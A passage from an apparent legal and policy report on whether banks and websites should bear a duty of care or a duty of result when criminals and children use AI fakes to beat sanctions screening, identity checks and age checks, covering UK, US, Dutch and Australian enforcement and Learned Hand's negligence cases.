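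The rule is not yet in force. Comments closed on 9 June 2026. The Federal Reserve, which had not joined the other banking agencies in April, voted 6–1 in July to propose a similar rule for the banks it supervises, according to Davis Polk's *Proposed AML/CFT program rules provide new framework for AML/CFT supervision and enforcement* (2026). Governor Michael Barr dissented, objecting that the enforcement standard was new and undefined and might make it harder to show that a bank's program fell short. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described the rules as proposals in late October, and no final version appears to have followed by early December.

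Lawyers doubt that the test would change much. Davis Polk notes that examiners already distinguish systemic problems from isolated ones. According to McGuireWoods' *Old Wine, New Bottles* (2026), FinCEN's director announced in 2014 that the agency would pursue "pervasive and systemic, or egregious, failures", so the proposal would mostly codify existing policy. Compliance Alliance's *Something Happening Here…What It Is Ain't Exactly Clear* objects that the key phrases are imprecise and that FinCEN asks the public to help define them.

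Banks might even face more fines for failures that do meet the test. FinCEN wants the four federal banking agencies to notify it at least 30 days before they take a significant supervisory action, although the Federal Reserve's own proposal omits this requirement. Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Proposed Rule Revising the AML Program Requirements for Financial Institutions* estimates that other authorities concluded about 35 money-laundering cases in 2025, compared with FinCEN's two, and warns that FinCEN could start adding its own penalties.

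Appel (2026), in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals*, reports that FATF and two other international bodies have concluded that the United States is falling short in combating money laundering. Opponents of the proposed higher enforcement threshold can cite this conclusion, but it concerns the whole American system and is not evidence that bank monitoring is the weak part.

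### Starling's partial list

In Britain, the Treasury's sanctions office can fine firms for breaching financial sanctions, and the FCA judges whether firms' controls are good enough. Since June 2022 the sanctions office has not had to show that a firm knew or suspected anything. In September 2024 the FCA fined Starling, an app-based bank, £28,959,426, reduced from £40,959,426 because the bank settled early.

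According to the FCA, Starling learned in January 2023 that its automated system had screened customers against only a fraction of the sanctions list since 2017. Over that period, the bank grew from about 43,000 customers to 3.6 million. Like Monzo, it also broke a restriction on high-risk customers, opening more than 54,000 accounts for 49,000 of them.

Starling's screening tool failed without a criminal having to defeat it. Foot Anstey's *Enforcement Watch* reports that the bank had no formal way to test or calibrate its screening, and that managers received no regular figures on it. Stephenson Harwood's *Starling Bank fined £29 million for financial crime systems and controls failings* quotes an internal review that found an apparent "capability gap" among those governing the bank, who did not understand the list well enough. Running a sample of listed names through the system would probably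 have exposed the fault in an afternoon.

The FCA fined Starling for failing to take reasonable care over its systems. The regulator did not have to prove that the bank had served a listed person, though Starling did report several possible sanctions breaches to the authorities. Here a duty of care is stricter than a duty of result, because Starling's poor screening would have breached the duty of care even if no listed person had ever applied to the bank.

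### bunq's freedom to choose its method

Dutch courts have considered how far a bank may design its own checks. bunq, an online bank, gave each new customer a "regular user profile", such as someone aged 18 to 60 who makes up to 150 payments a month and holds no more than €10,000. It built the profile from customer data with the help of AI, and most customers fitted it. In 2019 DNB, the Dutch central bank, objected that assigning a profile did not establish what a customer wanted the account for, and ordered bunq to change its approach.

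On 18 October 2022 the Netherlands' highest administrative court for economic matters ruled for bunq on this point. Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence* explains that the law requires a bank to establish the purpose of the relationship but does not prescribe how. bunq could therefore use the profile and monitor customers' payments against it. According to Vixio's *'A Historic Day'*, the judges noted that bunq had explained in detail how its method worked and why it reduced the risk of money laundering, and that DNB had not proved the method unlawful. A bank that can't explain how its vendor's model works would have a weaker case.

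bunq lost on other points. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) lists failures to investigate where customers' money came from, to establish who ultimately owned business customers, and to follow the rules on politically exposed persons, meaning people in prominent public positions and those close to them.

A bank that is free to choose its method must still use it well. DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025) announced a €2.6 million penalty because, from January 2021 to May 2022, bunq had not properly followed up warning signs in four high-risk files. bunq argued that it was a gatekeeper, not a detective agency. DNB's *Beslissing op bezwaar bestuurlijke boete Wwft bunq B.V* (2025) rejected the bank's objection without criticising how bunq combined fixed rules and machine learning. DNB accepted that this was bunq's choice and looked at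 whether each file showed that the bank had done what the law required.

DNB examined 36 files and found 24 inadequate. It had picked the private customers with a statistical model that looks for unusual cases, so two-thirds is not an estimate of how bunq treated its ordinary customers. The "result" that DNB says the law requires is a properly examined customer, not a bank free of criminals, so the duty is still one of care. bunq appealed in November 2025.

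The two bunq decisions suggest that a regulator will find it hard to fault a bank for choosing an AI monitoring tool that the bank understands and can explain, but much easier to fault it for ignoring the tool's alerts.

### AI and the evasion of monitoring

AI has helped criminals obtain the accounts they launder money through. FinCEN's November 2024 alert on deepfakes, which drew on banks' own reports, described criminals opening accounts with identities that AI had probably produced, then using the accounts to receive and launder the proceeds of fraud. Monitoring these accounts is harder because the bank is comparing payments with the expected behaviour of an invented person. But the bank can still see the payments, and FinCEN listed warning signs such as a burst of rapid transactions on a new account.

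Documented cases of criminals using AI to disguise the payments themselves are hard to find, and the nearest evidence is experimental. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on card-fraud detectors that learns by trial and error which payments get through. The attack worked on three datasets against two detection systems, and it required much less knowledge of its target than earlier attacks did.

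That result doesn't carry over directly to money laundering. A card thief finds out within seconds whether a payment has gone through, but a launderer often gets no feedback, because a monitoring tool may raise its alert after the money has moved, and American law forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them as suspicious. An attack that learns from its failures would therefore learn slowly, although a closed account would still give the launderer some information.

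Some official warnings go well beyond this evidence. Europol, the EU's police agency, suggested in its 2025 assessment of organised crime that autonomous AI could one day lead to criminal networks controlled entirely by AI. This forecast is not far-fetched, since software agents could do much of the routine work of running hundreds of accounts. But a bank that missed a laundering scheme in 2025 could not plausibly blame such a network without evidence that one was involved.

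FinCEN's proposal also lists machine learning and generative AI among the tools that might help firms catch criminals, and FinCEN would count their effective use in a bank's favour when deciding on enforcement.

### Is a duty of result fair when the attacker uses AI?

The objection to a duty of result is that it can condemn a firm that did nothing wrong. If no bank could have detected the arms dealer's deepfake, there is nothing the bank should have done differently. Generative AI makes this objection more pressing, because ordinary criminals can now produce fakes that once required a specialist.

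Defenders of the strict duty reply that it gives the firm running the control a reason to keep improving it, because the firm is liable for every miss. Under a duty of care, a firm has little legal reason to do more than the standard requires, and official standards tend to lag behind attackers. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this difference in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). He also showed that only strict liability makes a careful firm consider the harm it still causes when it decides how much business to do.

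Suppose a bank could spend $400,000 a year on a better tool that would stop 15 forbidden payments of $40,000 each. If its old tool already meets the legal standard, a duty of care gives it no reason to buy the new one. Under a duty of result, OFAC's base penalty for 15 unreported, non-egregious violations would be $750,000, so the new tool is worth buying if OFAC would discover all the payments. If OFAC would discover only half of them, the expected penalty falls to $375,000, and the bank saves money by keeping the old tool. A convincing false identity makes discovery less likely, so the incentive to buy a better tool is weakest for the attacks this report covers.

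Apple's case gives some support to the incentive argument. OFAC reports that Apple reconfigured its tool to catch variations in spelling, capitalization and company suffixes, and began reviewing the tool's logic every year. But Apple had already improved the tool before it settled, so the penalty can't be the only reason for the improvements.

A duty of result can also lead firms to turn away innocent people. The cheapest way for a bank to avoid missing a listed person may be to refuse anyone who has a similar name or comes from a particular country. The bank loses little by refusing them, but they may be left without an account.

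The incentive argument for fines is strongest where a better control exists or a firm could build one. A fine for missing a fake that nobody could have caught costs the firm money without giving it a useful incentive. OFAC can avoid that result by closing the case without action, and its penalty table keeps the fine low when a careful firm reports its own violation. The duty is therefore less harsh than it sounds for a large bank, but a small firm may spend more on lawyers than on the fine.

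A duty of result would be much harder to justify for transaction monitoring than for sanctions screening. A sanctions list identifies whom a firm must avoid, even if an impostor can use another name, but there is no list of criminal payments. A bank liable for every criminal payment it missed would protect itself by reporting almost anything unusual, and investigators would have to find the real cases among those reports.

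## Age checks and the "highly effective" standard

Age checks, like transaction monitoring, have no list to match against, so a website has to judge from a face, a document or an account whether each visitor is a child. The UK's Online Safety Act deals with this by setting a standard for the check as a whole. A site that publishes pornography must use age verification or age estimation to ensure that children are "not normally able" to encounter it, and its method must be highly effective at determining whether a user is a child. Services that let users post pornography, or harmful content about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, have a similar duty if children are likely to use them.

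This duty falls between a duty of care and a duty of result. "Ensure" suggests a duty of result, but "normally" leaves room for failures, and Ofcom accepts that some children may get past a compliant check. A site would not be in breach because one determined 15-year-old got in, but if most 15-year-olds could, it could hardly defend itself by showing that it had chosen its vendor carefully. An American bank is in a better position in that respect, because its "reasonable belief" test depends more on the quality of its procedures than on the number of impostors who beat them.

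### The four criteria

In its January 2025 guidance, Ofcom lists seven kinds of check that can be highly effective. Two of them use images, either matching a photo ID with an image of the user or estimating age from a face. The others use bank records, a mobile network's records, a credit card, the history of an email address, or a digital identity service. Asking users to tick a box saying they are 18 doesn't count. A site that uses a listed method must also show that its whole process meets four criteria.

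| Criterion | What the site must show | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Technical accuracy | The method judges age correctly in laboratory tests | The software often takes 16-year-olds for adults |
| Robustness | The method works in real use, including when children try to beat it | A child passes with a photo of an adult |
| Reliability | The method gives consistent answers and uses trustworthy evidence | The same face passes one day and fails the next |
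| Fairness | The method avoids bias between groups | The software makes more mistakes about users of one ethnicity |

A tool can do well on the first criterion and badly on the second. Software that estimates a user's age to within a year from her own face will estimate her father's age just as accurately from his photograph, so a child who presents that photograph will get in.

Ofcom sets no pass mark for any of the four criteria. Biometric Update's *Ofcom publishes highly anticipated age assurance statement* reports a trade body's complaint that the regulator had set no minimum accuracy and had not required independent audits. NIST sets a maximum rate at which American identity services may accept impostors. A fixed number would give careful sites a target and make breaches easier to prove, but it would also tempt sites to stop improving once they reached it. Without one, a site has to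 be able to explain why it thought its check was good enough.

A certificate can support that explanation but can't replace it. Ofcom says that using a service certified under the government's digital identity framework, or any other scheme, doesn't automatically make a site compliant, though it may help show that the site considered the criteria. If a vendor or laboratory did the testing, the site should understand which tests were run and how the results were measured.

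### What children can easily get hold of

Under the robustness criterion, Ofcom expects sites to identify, and take appropriate steps against, methods of circumvention that are "easily accessible to children" and that it is reasonable to assume children may use. This is the part of the criterion that matters most when attackers use generative AI. A custom-made silicone mask might fool a face estimator, but few 14-year-olds can get one, so a site probably need not plan for it. A photograph of a parent meets both conditions, since almost every child can get one and many would think of trying it.

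The two conditions depend on what children can do, so a site's duty can grow even if its software stays the same. Suppose a site installed a sound photo-ID check in January 2025, when faking a convincing picture of a driving licence took some skill with editing software. If a free app can now produce one from a typed request, the fake has become easily accessible. Once children start telling each other about the app, it is also reasonable to assume they will use it. The site now has to take steps against a fake it could reasonably have ignored when it installed the check. In the same guidance, Ofcom says a photo-ID check should detect falsified documents "that a child could create or obtain", and generative AI mainly expands what a child can create.

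According to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), a larger share of children use chatbots than the two-thirds of adults who do. This is good evidence that children can access generative AI, but weaker evidence for the second condition, because most of them presumably use it for homework and conversation. A regulator would want signs that children were using these tools on age checks, or at least discussing doing so.

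Such signs exist, although they predate the current tools. AVPA, the vendors' trade body, told Ofcom in evidence that users had tried fake driving licences generated online and avatars from computer games, and that social media spread these tricks quickly. A site that never looks at what teenagers post about its check would therefore find it hard to argue that it could not have known about them.

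Attacks that need technical skill are a harder case. An injection attack, for example, has usually taken more effort than holding up a picture, so a site could argue that it is beyond most children. That argument fails once somebody packages the technique in an app. Unlike a bank, which has to plan for criminals who will spend $300 on a kit, a site can often disregard attacks that cost money. But a method can become free within months, and then the site faces thousands of attackers at once.

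Ofcom asks only for "appropriate steps", and a site that adopts good liveness detection and document checks can be compliant even if a few fakes get through. Data protection law also limits how much data a site may collect and how often it may repeat a check.

If no available step works against a new fake, a bank can argue that nobody could have done better. That argument is weaker for a site, because it must use a process that is highly effective as a whole, and it can switch to a method that doesn't rely on images, such as a check of bank records, which a generated face can't fool. But other methods have their own weaknesses, since a child could use a parent's credit card, for example, and adults may dislike them. In a survey cited in Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), eight in ten people who had used online pornography said they felt uncomfortable proving their age with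 a credit card.

### How wrong a face estimate can be

Face estimation makes mistakes even when nobody is cheating. In May 2024, NIST published its first modern evaluation of the software, which tested six algorithms on about 11.5 million photographs from US government records. On visa photographs, the best algorithm's estimates were too high or too low by an average of 3.1 years, compared with 4.3 years for the best algorithm in NIST's 2014 test. The 2024 algorithms nearly always made larger errors on women's faces than on men's. NIST has kept testing new entries, so the leading products may now do better.

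An average error of three years is serious near the age limit. Ofcom therefore tells sites that use age estimation to set a "challenge age" above 18, as British shops do when they ask anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age. Users estimated to be below the challenge age must pass a second check, such as showing photo ID. In Ofcom's example, if tests show a significant risk that the software will misjudge a 17-year-old by seven years, the site should set the challenge age at 25.

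The table shows roughly how much difference this makes for users who have just turned 17. It assumes that errors follow a bell curve and are as likely to be too high as too low.

| Estimate needed to pass | 17-year-olds who pass if the average error is 3.1 years | 17-year-olds who pass if the average error is 1.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 18 (no challenge age) | 40% | 30% |
| 21 | 15% | 2% |
| 25 | 2% | Almost none |

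Without a challenge age, even the better software lets in three in ten 17-year-olds. A challenge age protects children but sends more adults to a second check. If the average error is 3.1 years and the challenge age is 25, about 90% of 20-year-olds and 10% of 30-year-olds need one.

Many firms had not followed this advice. Among the services in Ofcom's July 2026 report that used face estimation, just under two-thirds had a challenge age. The most common was 21. On these assumptions, that is adequate with the better software, but the other software lets through about one 17-year-old in seven. Four of the five social media services that put only their adult content behind a check had no challenge age.

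A challenge age does not stop a child who shows the camera the generated face of a 40-year-old man. A seven-year margin makes no difference because the software has estimated that face's age correctly. Liveness detection is meant to stop this attack. Of the 29 services using face estimation, 25 told Ofcom that they had it, two relied on video selfies, which Ofcom also treats as a form of liveness detection, and two were exploring whether to add it. NIST's error figures come from official photographs of people who were not trying to deceive anyone, so they do not measure how these defences perform.

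### What Ofcom found in its first review

Ofcom based its July 2026 report mainly on formal demands for information to 32 services (19 pornography, nine social media and four dating). Between July and December 2025, these services completed more than 69 million age checks, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. The sample is not representative, and Ofcom thinks the national total is much higher.

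Few children admit to getting round age checks. In one of Ofcom's surveys, 16% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they knew how to get round a highly effective check, and 5% said they had done it in the past year. In another, 5% of 11- to 17-year-olds said that in the past six months they had used a VPN, which can make a user appear to be in another country, to reach age-restricted content or features. Ofcom warns that both figures may be too low because children may not want to admit it to a researcher. Neither survey shows how often generative AI was involved. A teenager who borrows a parent's card and one who generates a false licence could both count as having got round a check.

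Ofcom also had data from software installed on people's devices, which doesn't depend on users answering honestly. Of 701 children aged 8 to 14, 8% visited a pornography service during a month, and half of those visited only services with age checks. Nearly nine in ten visits lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests that many children reached an age check and left. But 47% of the pornography services they visited had no age check, so a child who wanted pornography had little reason to learn how to get past one with a fake face.

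The evidence on older teenagers using dating apps is less reassuring. In December 2025, 12% of online 15- to 17-year-olds visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps, the same share as in May, before the new duties took effect. Average time on an app ranged from one to four hours during the month, which suggests that some were getting in. The December sample included only 118 teenagers, so 12% is about 14 people. The dating services reported that, among users who had completed a check, they later identified fewer than 0.04% as under 18. The services may have had very few children, but the tracking data make it more likely that they rarely found the ones they had. Two of the four services lacked liveness detection when Ofcom asked, and all four have since begun to improve their checks.

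Good checks seem affordable for most of these firms. The median cost was about £0.06 a check, and no firm that gave enough information paid more than £0.30. At the median price, a service that checks a million users pays £60,000, so a large platform could hardly argue that a better check was too expensive. Small free sites have a stronger case, because they earn little from each visitor and may have to recheck visitors who don't log in. Lost traffic hurts these firms more than the price of the checks. Daily visits to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third after the checks began, although some of the missing visitors may have been using VPNs that the data could not detect.

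### Checking the vendor

All but one of the 19 pornography services relied entirely on outside vendors. Ofcom found that some firms might not be doing enough to check that a vendor's product was highly effective, and several did not seem to evaluate their own process regularly. As part of their due diligence, Ofcom asks firms to make sure that somebody measures the right error rates and that nobody has changed a setting in a way that weakens the check.

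Several pornography services told Ofcom that their vendor sends them only a pass or a fail. This protects users who may not want a pornography site to have a copy of their passport, but it leaves the site unable to examine doubtful cases itself. The site can still ask the vendor for overall figures, such as the share of users who failed liveness detection each week, which reveal nothing about any one person. It can also hire a tester to try to beat the check.

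Ofcom also advises firms to monitor the share of users who pass and to investigate if it is unusually high or low. Across the pornography services, the share ranged from 44% to 96%. A service where 96% pass may have few child visitors, or its check may be letting them all in. The share is useful for spotting a badly configured tool, but like a bank's count of rejected applications, it is a poor way to detect new attacks.

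AVPA told Ofcom that attacks on age checks typically succeed only where a service has disabled or weakened a key safeguard. If that is right, the blame usually lies with the service that chose the settings. AVPA has an interest in this conclusion, but the claim fits Ofcom's finding that some services had left out challenge ages or liveness detection. It is also a reason for a firm to record who chose each setting and why.

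Four social media services in the sample asked users for their age, then used their own software to infer it from users' behaviour. Ofcom compared the number of users each service treated as children with its own estimate of how many children used the service. Some services' counts were consistently lower, so they may have missed a significant proportion of their child users. Ofcom's estimates include visitors who were not logged in, which could explain part of the gap. Ofcom wants services to replace or supplement this kind of software unless they have reliable evidence that it is highly effective.

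### The fines so far

By July 2026, Ofcom had opened 23 investigations covering 88 adult services. In 73% of cases, the service then added age checks or blocked British users. Ofcom had fined seven providers a total of £4.38 million. The July report gives the amounts but not the details of each case, so the table groups some fines by the most likely failing.

| Failing | Providers and fines |
|---|---|
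| No check | Itai Tech Ltd, £50,000; probably also 8579 LLC, £1.35 million; Kick Online Entertainment S.A., £800,000; the provider of fapello.com, £600,000; Youngtek Solutions Ltd, £500,000; First Time Videos LLC, £80,000 |
| A weak check | AVS Group Ltd, £1 million |
| A sound check that children beat | None known |

The "probably" is based on Ofcom's description of its priorities, which focused on sites that were gaining users because they had failed to put age checks in place. The law treats a site that only asks visitors to confirm they are 18 as having no age check, so some of these sites may have had a button for visitors to confirm their age.

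The AVS fine is the closest to a case about a defeated compliance tool. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, AVS let users prove their age by uploading a photo of an adult, and Ofcom found that children could get round this too easily. Doing so did not require generative AI. Ofcom's guidance had already listed using a still image of an adult as an example of a method that sites must be able to stop, so AVS could not argue that the attack was new.

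In the best-known British case about a large platform's age checks, the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined TikTok £12.7 million in April 2023, partly for using the data of children under 13 without their parents' consent. The ICO estimated that up to 1.4 million British children under 13 had used TikTok in 2020, although TikTok's rules barred them. It found that TikTok had not done enough to find and remove them, even though some senior employees had heard concerns. TikTok appealed. The children had mostly needed only to enter a false date of birth, so the case belongs with those in which the firm had no real check. It also concerned privacy law, which applies a different test.

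None of these cases shows what Ofcom would do to a site that had liveness detection, a sensible challenge age and regular testing, but whose age checks children beat with a new AI tool. The guidance suggests that the site would be safe for a while and would then have to respond. When it sets a fine, Ofcom considers how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and how much the firm gained from it, all of which would favour a site that reacted quickly.

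### Checking for age 16

The UK government has laid regulations before Parliament to bar under-16s from social media accounts from 26 May 2027, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt confirms initial 11 social media sites*. The platforms, which include TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Snapchat, will have to use age checks that meet the same "highly effective" standard.

Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026), published on 29 October, considers how those checks could work. Jackson (2026), in *Ofcom sets out "highly effective" UK age checks*, reports that it identifies four suitable methods, namely photo-ID matching, digital identity services, banking checks and face estimation. The list for age 18 has seven methods. A credit card, for example, shows that someone is at least 18, so it can confirm an adult's eligibility but not a 16-year-old's.

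VPNLab.io's *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026) reports that all four methods use photo ID as either the main check or the fallback. The error in face estimation helps to explain why. If the average error is 3.1 years, a platform has to set the challenge age at about 23 so that only 2% of 15-year-olds pass. About 94% of 17-year-olds would also fall below that age and have to prove their age another way. VPNLab.io reports that about 150,000 people aged 16 and 17 have neither a passport nor a driving licence. Telecompaper's *Ofcom recommends photo ID needed for social media age checks* says that teenagers without photo ID will probably have to get one.

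This arrangement will probably make fake documents more attractive to children. When the face estimator rejects a 15-year-old, the platform will ask for an ID, and an AI-generated one may be the easiest response. Tricks would also spread faster than they do for dating apps, because many more children want social media accounts. A platform would be wrong to concentrate on its face check while accepting any plausible picture of a passport.

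Jackson reports that Ofcom acknowledges no method completely prevents children from getting around it. Ofcom plans to monitor circumvention and publish a report on it within twelve months of the ban taking effect. Platforms may not have to check everyone, because some existing accounts contain reliable evidence that the user is old enough.

### Australia's "reasonable steps"

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required the platforms it covers to take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. This is close to a pure duty of care. According to VPNLab.io, the British government presents its own standard as tougher.

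The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, published guidance on the test in September 2025. The regulator does not prescribe a technology or expect platforms to verify every user's age, but it does not accept a self-declared age on its own. It encourages platforms to combine methods, so that they can use a second if the first leaves a user's age in doubt. The law itself forbids platforms from making government ID the only way to prove age. That gives Australian teenagers without a passport an option that the British plan may not, but it means that platforms have to rely more on faces and behaviour.

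eSafety deals with circumvention more explicitly than Ofcom does. Its examples include false identity documents, AI tools or deepfakes that make a child look older, and VPNs that hide the user's location. It expects platforms to try to prevent these, and to stop children whose accounts they have closed from simply opening new ones. An Australian platform therefore can't argue that deepfakes were unforeseeable. In Britain, a platform could at least dispute whether a particular fake was easily accessible to children.

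The two tests would differ most if a platform took every sensible precaution and many children still got through. The platform should have a good defence in Australia, where the law asks only for reasonable steps. In Britain, a check that fails for large numbers of children is hard to call highly effective, however much care the platform took. The difference shrinks if the platform could stop most of them by switching methods, because an Australian regulator could then call the switch a reasonable step.

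Early enforcement has concerned ordinary weaknesses. In January 2026, the Australian government said that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts that they had identified as belonging to under-16s. The figure does not measure how many children they missed. In March, eSafety said it had significant concerns about Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and that it was moving from monitoring to enforcement. One of its complaints was that platforms let children repeat the same age check until they passed.

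A limit on attempts would be an easy way to address that complaint, and some of the services in Ofcom's sample already had one. It also helps against AI fakes, because without a limit a child can keep trying generated faces until one works. eSafety has to go to court to obtain a penalty, so a judge may eventually have to decide whether leaving out such a simple control was reasonable.

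## What reasonable care means when attackers improve

The words "reasonable steps" give little help to an Australian judge who has to decide whether a platform needed a limit on attempts. American courts faced the same problem long before deepfakes, and two of their judgments, both about barges, still shape how lawyers think about it. Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, wrote both. His 1932 opinion concerns an industry that is slow to adopt better equipment, and his 1947 opinion concerns how much a careful business has to spend.

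### An industry that falls behind

In March 1928 two tugs, the Montrose and the T.J. Hooper, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. A gale struck them off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. According to the Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), the weather had looked fair when the tugs passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. But radio forecasts had predicted rising winds, and four other tows took shelter that day. The Montrose and the Hooper missed the forecasts because the only radios on board belonged to the crew and didn't work.

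Only one shipping line supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner in this case was following common practice. Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, a page of extracts, reproduces Hand's answer to that defence. Common practice is usually a fair guide to prudence, Hand wrote, but an industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and courts must decide in the end what care requires. The court held the tugs liable.

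Hand didn't need to go that far, because he found no settled custom of sailing without a radio. Some tugs had one and others did not, so he could say that the owners who thought radios necessary were right and the rest were too slack. Lawyers remember the broader statement, and it matters more here. Under it, a bank whose selfie check lacks liveness detection can't excuse itself merely by showing that its competitors' checks lack it too.

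The judgment doesn't oblige a firm to buy every new product. Hand noted that a radio cost little and was reasonably reliable if the owner maintained it. A bank that declined to buy a deepfake detector in 2024 could reply that such software often failed on images from outside the laboratory, which is a better excuse than the tug owner had. It would find it harder to justify setting no limit on repeated attempts, because a limit costs almost nothing.

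### Weighing cost against loss

The Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947) offers a way to decide when a precaution is worth requiring. In January 1944, workers moving barges in New York Harbor retied the lines of the Anna C, which was loaded with flour. The lines gave way, the barge drifted into a tanker, and the tanker's propeller broke a hole in the barge's hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking. The bargee, the man employed to look after her, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and had no good excuse for his absence.

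The question was whether the owner had been careless in leaving the barge unattended. Hand wrote that the duty to take a precaution depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L), and the burden of the precaution (B). Leaving out the precaution is careless if B is less than P multiplied by L. The owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, so it had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

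Hand said there could be no general rule about absent bargees, because the danger varies with place and time. It is greater in a storm, or in a crowded harbour where tugs constantly move barges. He also considered the burden on the bargee, who "must go ashore at times". By the same reasoning, relying on an unchanged identity check can become careless once cheap fakes make attacks common.

Suppose a British bank can buy an upgrade to its selfie check for £200,000 a year. The upgrade would stop 80% of the accounts that impostors now open, each of which causes a loss of £3,000. If impostors open 50 accounts a year, the upgrade stops 40 of them and saves £120,000. That is less than the upgrade costs, so the formula doesn't require it. If they open 400, the upgrade saves £960,000, and the bank would be careless not to buy it.

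The upgrade is worth £2,400 (80% of £3,000) for each fraudulent account that impostors would otherwise open. Dividing £200,000 by £2,400 gives a break-even of about 83 accounts a year. The bank may therefore refuse the upgrade at 80 accounts a year but not at 90.

A bank above the break-even isn't necessarily careless if it refuses this upgrade, because it may have a cheaper way to prevent many of the same losses. Suppose holding large payments from new accounts for a few days would cost £50,000 a year and prevent 60% of the losses. With 100 fraudulent accounts, the hold saves £180,000. Replacing it with the upgrade would save another £60,000 but cost another £150,000. The bank can therefore reasonably choose the hold over the upgrade, but it can't reasonably do neither.

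### What the formula leaves out

The break-even depends heavily on what the bank counts. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Break-even, in fraudulent accounts a year |
|---|---|
| Original example | 83 |
| The bank counts only its own loss, £250 an account | 1,000 |
| The upgrade also turns away 1,000 genuine applicants, each worth £150 to the bank | 146 |
| The upgrade stops 80% of fraudulent accounts in its first year, 40% in its second and 20% in its third | 143 |

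Ignoring losses that fall on other people makes the largest difference. The £250 figure is close to the compensation per account that the Amsterdam court awarded ABN AMRO, but most of the harm from such accounts falls on the people whom criminals trick into paying money into them. A bank that counted only its own losses would refuse the upgrade at 400 fraudulent accounts a year, even though the upgrade would save the bank £80,000 and everyone else £880,000. Hand's formula counts injuries to others, so the bank would be careless to refuse.

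The victims may be unable to make the bank pay. ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to review Fourth Circuit ruling* (2025) describes a case in which a criminal used a deceptive email to divert a company's payments to a credit union account. The name on the payment didn't match the account number. The Fourth Circuit held that the credit union wasn't liable because it had no actual knowledge of the mismatch, and in October 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Under that rule, a bank that never compares names and numbers is safer from a lawsuit than one that compares them and overlooks a warning. When private claims are this weak, a regulator's fine may be the only thing that makes a bank consider the victims' losses.

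The £150 in the table is the bank's lost profit, but a genuine applicant it wrongly refuses may also spend days finding another account or miss a salary payment. If the bank has to count the losses of deceived strangers, it should count these too. If each refusal costs the applicant £100, the upgrade's full cost becomes £450,000 and the break-even rises to about 188. A human reviewer who rescues most of the genuine applicants would lower it again, so a bank that cites harm to honest customers as a reason not to upgrade should expect to be asked whether it tried human review.

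Harm to a child has no agreed price, but a judge may not need an exact one. Suppose a pornography site could add a second test to its age check for an extra £0.06 a visitor, about what Ofcom found a whole check typically costs. A million checks would then cost £60,000 more. If the second test kept out 5,000 more children, that would be £12 a child, and few people would call the precaution too expensive. If it kept out only 50, that would be £1,200 a child, and the judge would have to think harder about what the children were seeing and how old they were. If the second test required a passport, the loss of adults' privacy would also count against it. In Britain, Parliament has already done some of this weighing by requiring a highly effective check, so a site can't defend a weaker one as better value.

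#### Attackers who respond

Unlike a gale that strikes moored barges, criminals look for the bank with the weakest check. An upgrade may also lose its value as they learn to beat it, as in the table's last row. Even with that decay, the upgrade is worth buying above 143 accounts a year, so a bank above that volume should still upgrade but insist on a short contract or regular updates from the vendor.

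Other banks' decisions also affect how many attacks a bank receives. Suppose a bank has 60 fraudulent accounts a year and reasonably declines the upgrade. Two competitors then buy it, criminals move from those banks to this one, and its 60 fraudulent accounts become 180. The upgrade is now worth buying even if it becomes less effective over time, though its price and quality haven't changed. In the T.J. Hooper case, another tug line's use of radios was evidence that the precaution was sensible. When attackers can choose their targets, a competitor's upgrade is similar evidence, but it also increases the danger to every firm that hasn't upgraded.

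But if half of the impostors the upgrade stops open accounts elsewhere, the bank saves £2,400 for each fraudulent account it avoids, while society saves only £1,200. For society, the upgrade then breaks even at 167 accounts instead of 83. This is a reason for regulators to set minimum standards for the whole industry, because a precaution that mainly moves fraud elsewhere when one bank adopts it may prevent fraud when all banks do.

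#### Judging afterwards

The formula uses the probability of fraud as it reasonably appeared when the firm made its decision, because a fraud can seem more likely in hindsight than it was. If a bank had good grounds to expect 50 fraudulent accounts and impostors opened 400, its decision to refuse the upgrade may still have been careful. That excuse gets weaker during the year, because a bank that has found 150 such accounts by June has to redo the calculation.

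The estimate also has to allow for frauds that the bank hasn't found. If a bank discovers only one impostor in three, the 50 it knows about imply 150 in total, and the upgrade would save £360,000. If the bank counts only the frauds it has found, the formula can make the upgrade look unnecessary just because the bank didn't look hard for fraud.

### When criminals beat a bank's payment security

No court seems to have applied Hand's formula to a selfie check. The closest decided cases concern stolen payments, where a criminal got past a bank's security and sent money out of a company's account. The judge had to decide whether the bank or the company bore the loss. The attacks used stolen passwords instead of fake faces, but the judge was also asking how far the bank could trust a tool that failed.

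Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that American states have adopted, a bank normally bears the loss from a payment that its customer did not authorise. Massachusetts's version, the General Court's *Section 4A-202*, lets the bank shift the loss to the customer if the two agreed on a security procedure, the procedure was "commercially reasonable", and the bank proves that it followed the procedure and accepted the payment in good faith. To decide whether a procedure is reasonable, the judge considers the customer's wishes and usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and the procedures that similar banks and customers generally use. A customer who refuses a reasonable procedure and agrees in writing to the risks of a weaker one bears the loss.

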